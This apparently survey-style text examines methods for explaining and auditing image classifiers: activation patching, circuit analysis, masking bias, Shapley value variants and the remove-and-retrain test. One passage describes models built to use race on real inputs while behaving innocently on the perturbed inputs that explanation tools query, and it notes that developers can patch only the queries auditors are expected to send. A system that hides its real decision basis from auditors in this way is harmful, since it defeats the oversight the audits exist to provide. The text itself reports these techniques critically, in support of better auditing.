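Tests on inputs and outputs can establish what a classifier responds to, but some researchers object that they can't show how it computes the response. Suppose two networks both match the toy bus on all sixteen maskings. Network A has a unit that is on when quadrants 1 and 2 are both visible, and it returns "bus" if that unit is on or quadrant 3 is visible. Network B has one unit for "1 or 3" and another for "2 or 3", and it returns "bus" if both are on. Hiding quadrants can't distinguish A from B. But if an experimenter hides the whole image and forces one of these units on, A returns "bus" and B does not. The difference matters to someone who wants to stop the network from relying on quadrant 3, because they would have to cut one connection in A and two in B.

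### What auditors can learn from queries

Casper and colleagues make the practical case on behalf of auditors, who examine AI systems from outside the company that built them. They argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows which queries to expect can also correct only those answers and leave the flaw in place.

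Their example of what white-box access adds is a language model that may pander to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it didn't pander. It would be much stronger evidence if even a trained classifier couldn't recover the user's politics from the model's activations. The same test would suit a chest X-ray classifier that might rely on a hospital's marker.

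Casper and colleagues add that black-box explanations often mislead because they fail to identify which features cause the output. This criticism is fairer for importance scores than for a pixel set tested by running the classifier on it.

Intervening inside a network requires white-box access, which developers of proprietary models rarely grant. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading systems had relied on queries. Developers worry about leaks, and a close inspection could expose flaws that damage their reputation or make them legally liable. One proposed solution is an interface through which auditors run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such an interface is hard to design, since even harmless-looking outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, might allow someone to reconstruct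 the weights. Another proposal is for auditors to work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access may not be enough. But a hospital whose vendor reveals only the top label cannot use any of the methods below.

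### Letting activations choose the masks

The mildest use of white-box access is to keep intervening on pixels but use the network's activations to choose which pixels to hide together. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for ViTs. After its last block of layers, a medium-sized ViT represents each patch as 768 numbers. ViT-CX takes the first number from every patch, arranges these numbers in a grid by patch position, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and uses it as a mask. It does the same with the other 767 numbers. Most of these masks are nearly identical, so it merges similar ones, which leaves about 63 per image. It then runs the classifier on each masked image and scores each pixel by the results for the masks that show it.

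Xie and colleagues found two problems with this procedure. In a photograph of a goldfish, one mask hid the fish and kept the background, yet the ViT still gave "goldfish" a score of 0.973. The hole had the shape of a fish. They therefore add faint random noise ε, mainly to the hidden pixels, and correct for whatever the noise does to the whole image:

$$s(M)=f(x\odot M+\varepsilon)+\bigl[f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

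Here x ⊙ M is the image x with the mask M applied. The corrected score for the fish-shaped hole was 0.012, while a mask that kept the fish still scored 0.993.

The other problem comes from overdetermination. For about a fifth of ImageNet images, the average score over all the masks was above 0.9, because almost any part of the image was enough for the label. A pixel's total score then mostly reflects how many masks include it, so ViT-CX divides the total by that number. Without the two corrections, the share of maps whose highest point fell inside the marked object dropped from 87% to 68% on one ViT.

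On the same ViT, masks made from activations did much better than 5,000 random ones, with a higher insertion area (0.802 against 0.734) and a lower deletion area (0.211 against 0.323). The activations therefore contain useful information about which pixels belong together. But plain occlusion had almost the same insertion area, 0.801, so the advantage over black-box methods depends on the measure.

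### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another without changing the input pixels, so any change in the output is an effect of the copied activations.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn this into an attribution method called CAAP. They object to testing a patch by hiding it, because other patches may carry the same evidence. They also object to showing a patch by itself on a blank image, because it loses its context. By the middle layers of a ViT, a patch's token has gathered information from the rest of the object, and CAAP tests the token in that state:

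1. Run the ViT on the image x and on a white image x₀, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Choose a patch p, and let S(p) be the 3-by-3 block of patches around it.
3. In the first two thirds of the layers, combine the photograph's activations inside the block with the white image's activations everywhere else:

$$h_l(c^*)_{S(p)}=h_l(x)_{S(p)},\qquad h_l(c^*)_{\neg S(p)}=h_l(x_0)_{\neg S(p)}$$

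4. Let the class token, which gathers the result, read this mixture layer by layer. In the remaining layers, the tokens in the block are also updated as usual.
5. Take the final class score as the attribution of patch p.
6. Do the same for every patch. In practice this happens in parallel, with a separate class token for each patch that can read only that patch's mixture.

In the formula, h_l stands for the activations at layer l and c* for the mixed run. The block matters because a single token transfers too little information, and results were clearly worse without the neighbours. Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds because attention changes with depth. In the early layers, patches increasingly attend to other patches of the same object, but in the late layers they attend more to the background, so a token no longer represents its own part of the image.

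The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area on ImageNet, in percentage points, so higher is better. DINOv2 is a ViT trained without labels, and DeiT3 is a ViT trained with an improved recipe. Libra IxG+ is a gradient method that corrects an imbalance in how gradients flow through a ViT. The last column shows the result of inserting the same 3-by-3 block into a blank image as pixels.

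| Large ViT | CAAP | Best of nine other methods | Inserting pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 (ViT-CX) | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 (Libra IxG+) | 31.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 (ViT-CX) | 29.6 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 (Libra IxG+) | 31.2 |

CAAP led by a wide margin on three of the networks. On DeiT3, it had the lowest deletion area by a small margin, but four other methods had a better insertion area. CAAP also localised objects well on three networks, where the highest point of its map fell on the object 73% to 83% of the time. On DINOv2, the figure was only 41%, against 45% for ViT-CX and 52% for inserting pixels.

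The last column is the most informative, because inserting pixels requires only queries to the network. Izadi and colleagues print lower figures for it (10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2), but these don't match their own insertion and deletion areas, which the column above uses. If those areas are right, inserting pixels did slightly better than all nine other published methods on CLIP and DINOv2, and came within about two points of CAAP on DeiT3. CAAP still did better on every network, by up to 17 points, so patching activations does help.

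### Cutting connections

CAAP still produces a heat map, which doesn't show which units inside the network produce the prediction. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, look for those units by intervening on the weights. Starting at the last hidden layer, they cut one unit's connection to a class output, run the network on many images of that class, and measure how much the class score changes. They then test whether the change is statistically significant at the 5% level. A unit is critical for the class if cutting its connection lowers the score, and harmful if cutting it raises the score.

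The method then moves back one layer. For each unit there, it cuts all of that unit's connections to the critical units at once and repeats the test. It continues back to the first layer, producing a graph of the units that matter for the class and the connections between them.

The graph stayed stable when Ahmad and colleagues weakened the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, with at least 98% of its units appearing every time. In four CNNs trained on ImageNet, accuracy on a class collapsed after they switched off fewer than 20% of its critical units. Even half of the critical units made up less than 4% of the network on average. This result would be easier to judge if their plots also showed the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen units.

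They also propose the method as a way to repair a classifier without retraining it, and report that switching off a few units that were harmful for a class improved accuracy on that class. However, a unit that is harmful for one class may be critical for another, so the repair needs to be checked on every class.

If two units carry the same evidence, the graph can leave out both, because testing units one at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. Ahmad and colleagues tested only CNNs. They intend the graphs for engineers, since a list of critical units means little to anyone else.

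### Finding concepts in the activations

Explanations that change what an image shows depend on someone suggesting the right concept to change. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract concepts from the activations instead. They collect images that the classifier assigns to one class, including wrongly labelled ones, because the aim is to explain the classifier and not the true labels. They cut crops from these images and record each crop's activations at one layer. With n crops and p activations per crop, this gives an n-by-p table A. CRAFT approximates A as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

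$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of W is a pattern of activations, which CRAFT treats as a concept, and U gives how much of each concept each crop contains. Because the entries of U and W can't be negative, concepts never cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. A person names a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", the concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

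A concept that people recognise may still have no effect on the label. CRAFT therefore measures each concept's importance with the total Sobol index, applied here to concepts instead of image regions. The method thus intervenes on the activations, though on patterns that span many units.

In one example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed where the evidence was but didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. This is a plausible explanation of the error, and nobody had to specify the concepts beforehand. But "ski pants" is still a guess based on a set of image crops, and another person might have called the same concept "thick trousers".

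### Where a feature is active and what causes it

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one visual pattern, such as a human face.

Researchers usually name a feature after the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that this can be misleading in ViTs, because self-attention moves information between patches. In one picture, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background. A heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation, and the feature became active only when pills and a frowning face appeared together.

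To find what causes a feature to activate, Han and colleagues compute an attribution map for the feature's activation instead of the class score. They check the map with an insertion test, in which they add patches to a blank image in order of attributed importance and measure how quickly the feature's activation returns. Across the layers they tested, the activation returned much faster than when they ordered patches by how active the feature was on them. The difference was small for features that are active on the same patches that cause their activation.

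Han and colleagues also manually inspected the first 100 features at each layer of a large CLIP model. Features whose activity was in the wrong place were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. These judgements are subjective, as Han and colleagues concede, but the trend fits what is known about attention in late layers.

A high score for a patch in a CAAP map means that the activations at that position favour the class, but this finding also implies that the pixels that produced them may be elsewhere in the image. CAAP avoids the layers where this problem is worst by stopping two thirds of the way through the network, at layer 16 of 24 for example. It can't avoid the problem entirely, because it relies on tokens having already gathered information from other patches.

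### States the network may never reach

In a CAAP run, nine tokens come from a photograph and all the others from a white image. Real inputs would probably never produce this combination, so the class score may reflect network behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions create out-of-distribution patterns. They found that replacing the white image with black, noise or the average colour hardly changed the insertion and deletion scores. This suggests that the choice of blank image matters little, but it is weaker evidence that the mixing is harmless, because every version combines tokens from two images.

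They also suggest that ViTs handle unusual inputs better than CNNs do. On four CNNs, CAAP's insertion-minus-deletion score was only 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than the score for hiding blocks of pixels, so there is little reason to prefer patching activations in those networks.

An intervention may also activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use and so misrepresent the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues raised this concern about a method for language models, and Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model. The reply is sound if prediction and control are the goal, but it doesn't establish that the explanations describe what normally happens. The choice of replacement values can also determine the result. In a test on language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero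 with resampling them, which usually means substituting values from other inputs. The two procedures gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Results also depend on the choice of layers. When Izadi and colleagues patched only the first few layers, the activations carried little evidence for the class, and when they patched nearly all of them, the scores got worse again. They chose to patch two thirds of the layers after trying every cutoff on the same four networks, and with the same measures, that they used to compare CAAP with other methods. This gives CAAP some advantage, but probably a modest one, because the same rule also gave it the best insertion-minus-deletion score on the medium-sized versions of all four networks.

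The concepts CRAFT finds depend on the layer it uses, because late layers merge concepts that earlier layers keep apart. If a concept looks incoherent, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer. This can split one concept for parachutes into several clearer ones, although a person still has to decide which concepts need splitting.

### Several accounts of the same behaviour

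The most serious objection is that looking inside the network may not settle how it computes its answer. Researchers often describe the mechanism as a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when it runs without the rest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one such account can pass the usual tests, a property called identifiability.

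A tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, was trained to return 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, there were 536 ways to assign logic gates, such as "and" or "or", to the units of each of these circuits that fitted the units' activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, proposing two algorithms for the task and then searching for places where the network might carry them out. To test a match, they intervened on a step of the algorithm and on the corresponding activations, then checked that the algorithm and the network gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, as if one network were both A and B from the start of this section.

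Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't leave a unique one. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Some of this variety is harmless. A network may actually have several circuits that are each sufficient for a label, just as an image can contain several sufficient pixel sets. Conflicting interpretations of the same circuit are harder to accept, because they give different accounts of how it works.

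Researchers have since looked for the same problem in larger models, mostly language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that many inevitably produce almost the same output, and small differences don't matter if the model's preferred answer is well ahead of the others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* is more encouraging. It tested every subset of the neurons in question and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer but less common when it was confident.

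These circuits may be versions of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares them to biological systems in which different structures perform the same function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation can't be unique because it always depends on the chosen level of detail, so researchers should ask whether two interpretations are equivalent. But they need to check this in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies the use of circuits as formal evidence, tested its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

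Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. By this standard, the results of individual interventions still count. If copying a patch's activations into the blank run raises the score for "bus", it does so however many circuits fit the network. The reply is less useful to an auditor who wants to rule out failures on untested inputs, because two circuits can agree on every image in a test set and differ on the next one. An auditor who has found one of them can't yet say what the network will do on that next image.

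## What should replace the hidden part of an image

Most of the methods described so far hide part of an image and run the classifier on the rest. But a photograph with black or grey squares is unlike almost anything in the training data, so a change in the output may come from the squares rather than the missing content. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) shows eight photographs that a ResNet50 labelled correctly until parts were masked. The model then labelled a panda "soccer ball", a corgi "doormat", and a brambling (a small bird) "crossword puzzle".

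The toy bus shows how this can distort an explanation. Quadrants 1 and 2 are on top, and 3 and 4 are below. Suppose the classifier works as before, except that it returns "crossword" when exactly two quadrants are hidden and they lie on a diagonal. Only the masking that hides quadrants 1 and 4 loses the label "bus". The Shapley values, which average each quadrant's contribution over all orders of revealing them, change from 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0 to 1/4, 1/12, 7/12 and 1/12. Quadrant 4 now gets as much credit as quadrant 2 solely because of the pattern of the mask, since its content never matters.

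### How strongly networks react to masks

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches and removed increasing numbers of them, either in random order or in order of salience. They painted the removed patches black for a ResNet50, but for a small ViT they dropped the corresponding tokens after the network had added a position to each one. The ViT needs no replacement for the missing tokens because self-attention accepts any number of them. A CNN needs replacement pixels because its filters slide over a complete grid.

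When Jain and colleagues blacked out a quarter of the patches, most of the ResNet's new labels were barely related to the original ones. With half of the patches black, its labels were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its labels changed quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first. The ViT usually kept its label with large parts of the image missing, and when the label changed, the new one tended to be related to the old one.

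Replacing black with the average colour of the data set, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results. Very large patches reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They plotted a ResNet50's accuracy against the fraction of patches removed and calculated the area under the curve, so a higher number means that the network stayed accurate longer as patches were removed. The last row is their own method, layer masking, which keeps hidden content out of the network's calculations.

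| Masking | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When patches of the image were replaced with black or grey, removing random patches reduced accuracy more than removing the most salient ones first. The opposite should happen if the drop in accuracy measures lost evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches usually form one block. This result makes it more likely that gradient maps get good deletion scores because their masking is scattered.

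The bias carries over to explanations. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for the ResNet with eight masking colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. These patches overlapped barely more than those from random explanations. They then masked the top-ranked patches according to four explanations: the ResNet's own, one from an identical network with a different random start, one from the ViT, and a random one. All four changed the ResNet's labels at about the same rate, so this common test did not distinguish real explanations from random ones. When they repeated the test on the ViT by dropping tokens, the ViT's own explanation changed the most labels, and the random one had little effect.

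Minimal sufficient pixel sets can also change a lot with the masking value, which many users will leave at its default. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran ReX on three CNNs with four constant masking values: the lowest, the highest, the average and zero. They compared the resulting sets by Dice score, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. The average score between sets from two different masking values was between 0.50 and 0.65 on ImageNet, depending on the network, and between 0.31 and 0.39 on PASCAL VOC.

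### Five ways to fill the hole

Suppose someone hides the snout in a photograph of a dog. The common replacements differ in what they put there.

| Replacement | What fills the hole | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant value | black, grey or another single colour | the network may react to the colour or the outline |
| Blur | a smeared snout | some of the evidence remains |
| Inpainting | whatever a generative model produces, perhaps a new snout | the evidence may come back |
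| Draw from other images | the same area of a random photograph, such as grass or a wheel | the result may be an impossible image |
| Draw given the visible part | the same area of photographs that match the rest of the dog | parts that the model ignores can get credit |

Filling the hidden region with a constant colour can itself affect the prediction. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects in black, a ResNet often labelled prairie grouse as "black grouse". The outline of the hidden region can also matter, since a black patch in the shape of sunglasses resembles sunglasses. To measure this effect, they covered each object exactly, then cut the same mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner. The broken mask has the same colour and area but no useful outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap in accuracy between the exact and broken masks was much smaller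 with black or grey than with layer masking, which suggests that the network was using the outline. Training a ResNet on images with grey patches made it much less sensitive to grey, but it still relied on the outline for some classes.

Blurring a region avoids hard edges, and it reduced the bias in Jain and colleagues' tests. But they could still roughly recognise the contents of photographs they had blurred completely. If the classifier can too, a small drop in its score when a region is blurred doesn't show that the region was unimportant.

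Inpainting gives a natural-looking picture, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that it may put the snout back. The score would then hardly change, and the snout would seem unimportant.

### Averaging over many replacements

The last two rows of the table are rules for averaging over many possible fillings. Let x be the image, S the set of visible regions, and X a random image from the data, with the subscripts S and S̄ marking its visible and hidden regions. The interventional expectation is

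$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

It keeps the visible regions of x and takes the hidden ones from random images, whether or not they fit. The conditional expectation is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

It uses only images whose visible regions match those of x. Shapley values can start from either one.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that takes two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and returns X₁ without using X₂. The two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 as often as they are 1. The case to explain is when both are 1.

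| Visible inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of X₁** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Shapley value of X₂** | 0 | 1/4 |

The two columns differ only when X₂ alone is visible. The interventional version fixes X₂ at 1 and draws X₁ from all the data, so the average output is 1/2. The conditional version uses only the cases where X₂ is 1. X₁ is also 1 in all of them, so the average output is 1. Under the conditional version, revealing X₂ first raises the expected output by 1/2, while revealing it second adds nothing. X₂ is credited with the average of the two, 1/4, even though the program never uses it.

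Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this definition is wrong and that the interventional expectation is correct. The inputs of a program cause its output, so measuring the effect of some inputs means setting them and leaving the others as they would normally be. Setting inputs breaks their links with the others but keeps the links among those others. The hidden inputs should therefore all be drawn from the same random case, regardless of the visible ones, as in the first formula. Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

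Shapley values give zero to any player who contributes nothing, but this guarantee applies to the function v in the table, not to the program f. X₂ contributes nothing to f, yet it gets 1/4 because v in the conditional column depends on whether X₂ is visible.

The usual objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that could not exist. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show a handwritten digit with some pixels kept and the rest taken from other digits, which produces a jumble of strokes. A network is not trained on such pictures, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

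Frye and colleagues also built a test case where they knew the right answer. Each data point had 20 numbers, normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, the first five numbers were close to the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. The interventional version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors. Frye and colleagues traced the interventional version's failures to the splicing, which turned ordinary combinations of numbers into new outliers.

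This is good evidence that splicing can mislead someone who wants to know what is unusual about a data point. It is weaker evidence about the detector, because the reference answer describes how Frye and colleagues generated the data, and even a perfectly accurate detector can use the other 15 numbers.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by each version and set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, which makes that ranking more useful to an applicant who wants a loan. In the other experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that they depended on 40 of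 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use but that were closely correlated with genes it did use.

Explaining a classifier's decision resembles the loan case, as do most applications of explainable AI, according to Chen and colleagues. The interventional version is therefore the better choice here, but the objection about impossible inputs still stands. When two features always appear together, only an unrealistic input can show which one the model relies on. In the two-input example, a program that returns X₁ and a program that returns X₂ give the same output for every input that occurs in the data. Telling them apart requires an input where X₁ and X₂ differ.

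The conditional version is also hard to compute for images, because almost no two photographs share the same visible pixels, which leaves no matching images to average over. Frye and colleagues therefore train either a generative model to supply the hidden part or a second network to estimate the average directly. The explanation then depends on how good the trained model is.

### Innocent explanations for a biased model

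If a model behaves differently on altered inputs than on real ones, an explanation based on altered inputs can misrepresent how the model classifies real ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". An explanation of its decision on a real photograph of a dog would partly reflect this response to black pixels.

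Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can create such a difference on purpose. LIME and SHAP explain a model mainly from its outputs on altered data, which a model can often distinguish from real data. Slack and colleagues built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real data but followed a harmless rule for altered data. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the sensitive feature then got no credit, although it determined every real decision. These models worked with records about people, but the method does not depend on that, and masked photographs are even easier to tell from real ones.

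In a subtler case, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The zero correctly reflects that the network no longer uses this input, but it doesn't prove that the network is fair, because it probably infers the same information from other inputs. The two networks had similar conditional scores, which is an advantage for someone checking for bias.

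A hospital that can only query its vendor's classifier should not treat a reassuring heat map as proof of what the classifier relies on. Missingness bias can make the map misleading even if the vendor hasn't cheated.

### Leaving the region out

Some methods avoid choosing a replacement by leaving the hidden region out of the calculation, which for ViTs means dropping its tokens. Kang and colleagues look for spurious cues by dropping one token at a time and recording how much the score for the correct class falls. They then compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside it. If dropping the outside tokens lowers the score more, the model is probably relying on something other than the object, such as a watermark.

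On a ViT trained with labels, removing the 20 tokens that Kang and colleagues' method ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for those that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This comparison favours their method, because the method ranks tokens by the effect of removing them. Dropping one token at a time also has the same weakness as occlusion when several parts of the image would each be enough to produce the label.

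A ViT that has always received all 196 tokens in training has never seen an image with missing tokens, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they write that such an image stays within the model's natural input space. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still detect the outline of the hole. A better argument for dropping tokens comes from an experiment by Jain and colleagues, who trained new networks on images with half of the patches missing. This greatly changed how the ResNet responded to missing patches but hardly changed how the ViT did, so the original ViT seems to have handled missing tokens well already. Some of its advantage comes from the architecture, since a ViT with blacked-out patches was also much less biased than the ResNet, though dropping tokens worked better still.

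For CNNs, Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking sends the mask through the network together with the image:

1. Before each convolution, set the hidden positions to zero. Then fill the ones next to the edge with the average of their visible neighbours, and continue until the filled strip is as wide as the filter.
2. Apply the convolution.
3. Count a position in the output as visible if at least one visible position contributed to it, and treat the others as hidden in the next layer.
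4. When the network averages over all positions near the end, divide by the share that is still visible.

The filling matters because a sudden jump to zero would activate filters that detect edges. Layer masking had an area under the accuracy curve of 0.560, averaged over several ways of dividing up the image and removing the pieces. Without the filling, the area was 0.450, hardly better than with plain grey (0.440). With layer masking, a ResNet50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet after half of each image's patches were removed at random.

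Chanchal and colleagues' ConvAD also switches off activations, but it doesn't fill the hidden part with made-up values. For each position in a layer's output, it calculates the share of that position's inputs that were visible. If this share is at or below a threshold τ, ConvAD sets the activation to zero before the next convolution. Chanchal and colleagues prove that when nothing is hidden, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original, which layer masking does not guarantee.

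In their main illustration, the CNN EfficientNet-V2 classifies an image of an ibex, a wild goat. Masking with four constant values and with ConvAD produces five different pixel sets, all of which the network labels "ibex". Only ConvAD's set contains any part of the animal. The other sets may get the label partly because of the colour around them. But the network might also have learned to associate ibexes with their surroundings, so the set that looks most sensible to a person is not necessarily the most faithful one.

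The main test measured robustness by pasting each pixel set onto 100 other backgrounds and counting how often the label stayed the same. It covered three CNNs, with 150 images from each of three collections. On plain coloured backgrounds, ConvAD's sets were 30% to 40% more robust on average than those of other methods. Robustness was much lower on real photographs of other classes, where the label stayed the same only about 20% of the time, even for sets that had to reach 90% of the original confidence.

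Size could explain part of ConvAD's advantage, because a larger set covers more of the new background. These are the average sizes of ReX's sets on ImageNet, as a share of the image, with no minimum confidence:

| CNN | Zero | Lowest value | Highest value | ConvAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 2.9% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 9.3% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 16.3% |
| RegNetY | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 7.7% |

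Chanchal and colleagues report that ConvAD's lead was clearest on RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, the two networks where its pixel sets were much larger than all the others. They argue that ConvAD finds different pixels, not just more of them, because its sets overlap little with the rest. Low overlap is partly due to size, since a set entirely inside one four times as large has a Dice score of only 0.4. But the average score on RegNetY was 0.23, so the sets there do seem to differ in content. Comparing sets of equal size would show how much of ConvAD's lead remains.

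ConvAD also has a leakage problem. A filter at the edge of the mask combines visible and hidden positions into one output that can't be separated. If ConvAD keeps that output, the hidden area still has some influence, and if it discards the output, it loses visible evidence. With scattered masks, nearly every filter position is mixed. Chanchal and colleagues set τ to 0 in all their experiments and call this the strictest setting, but by their own definition it is the most lenient, because it switches off only positions whose inputs were all hidden. Layer masking uses the same rule in step 3, so the two methods now differ mainly in that layer masking fills in the edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that this filling preserved accuracy much better, while Chanchal and colleagues got more robust pixel sets without it. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different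 measures, but they leave it unclear which treatment of the edges is more faithful.

Both methods require white-box access because the user has to change what happens between layers. If ReX uses ConvAD, it can therefore no longer rely on queries alone. The current version of ConvAD works only for CNNs.

### Retraining after removal

Another response is to train the network on masked images so that they become normal inputs for it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a test of attribution maps, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the maps rank important pixels highest, accuracy should fall sharply.

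Hooker and colleagues show why an ordinary deletion test is hard to interpret. A ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new ResNet50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the label therefore remained, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

On the ROAR test, three basic methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, ranked pixels no better than chance. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image made the results worse, but squaring the maps before averaging gave results far better than chance. Popular methods have done this badly on few other tests, but it is not clear that ROAR measures faithfulness.

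The map explains the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, it is less safe to conclude that the pixels were uninformative to the original network. In 90 of the 100 invented street photographs, a car and a bicycle are either both present or both absent. A correct map for a classifier that relies on bicycles would highlight the bicycles. If a tester removes them and retrains, the new network can use cars instead and still be right 90% of the time, so the correct map would look poor. Hooker and colleagues note that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy, and they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to detect this. But if accuracy falls only once the cars are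 removed too, the test still does not show which of the two the original classifier used.

*GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR's results reflect which features matter in the data set more than they reflect a particular model. An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this. Using survey data with ten yes-or-no features, they trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. The results matched the conditional Shapley values of a single fixed model, the version that is true to the data. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs in the same way as the conditional expectation, and has the same drawback.

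The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. A precise map of a pair of sunglasses leaves a sunglasses-shaped hole, and a network that trains on thousands of such holes could learn to recognise them. Accuracy would then stay high because the map was good. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps, so a map may score better only because it is blurrier.

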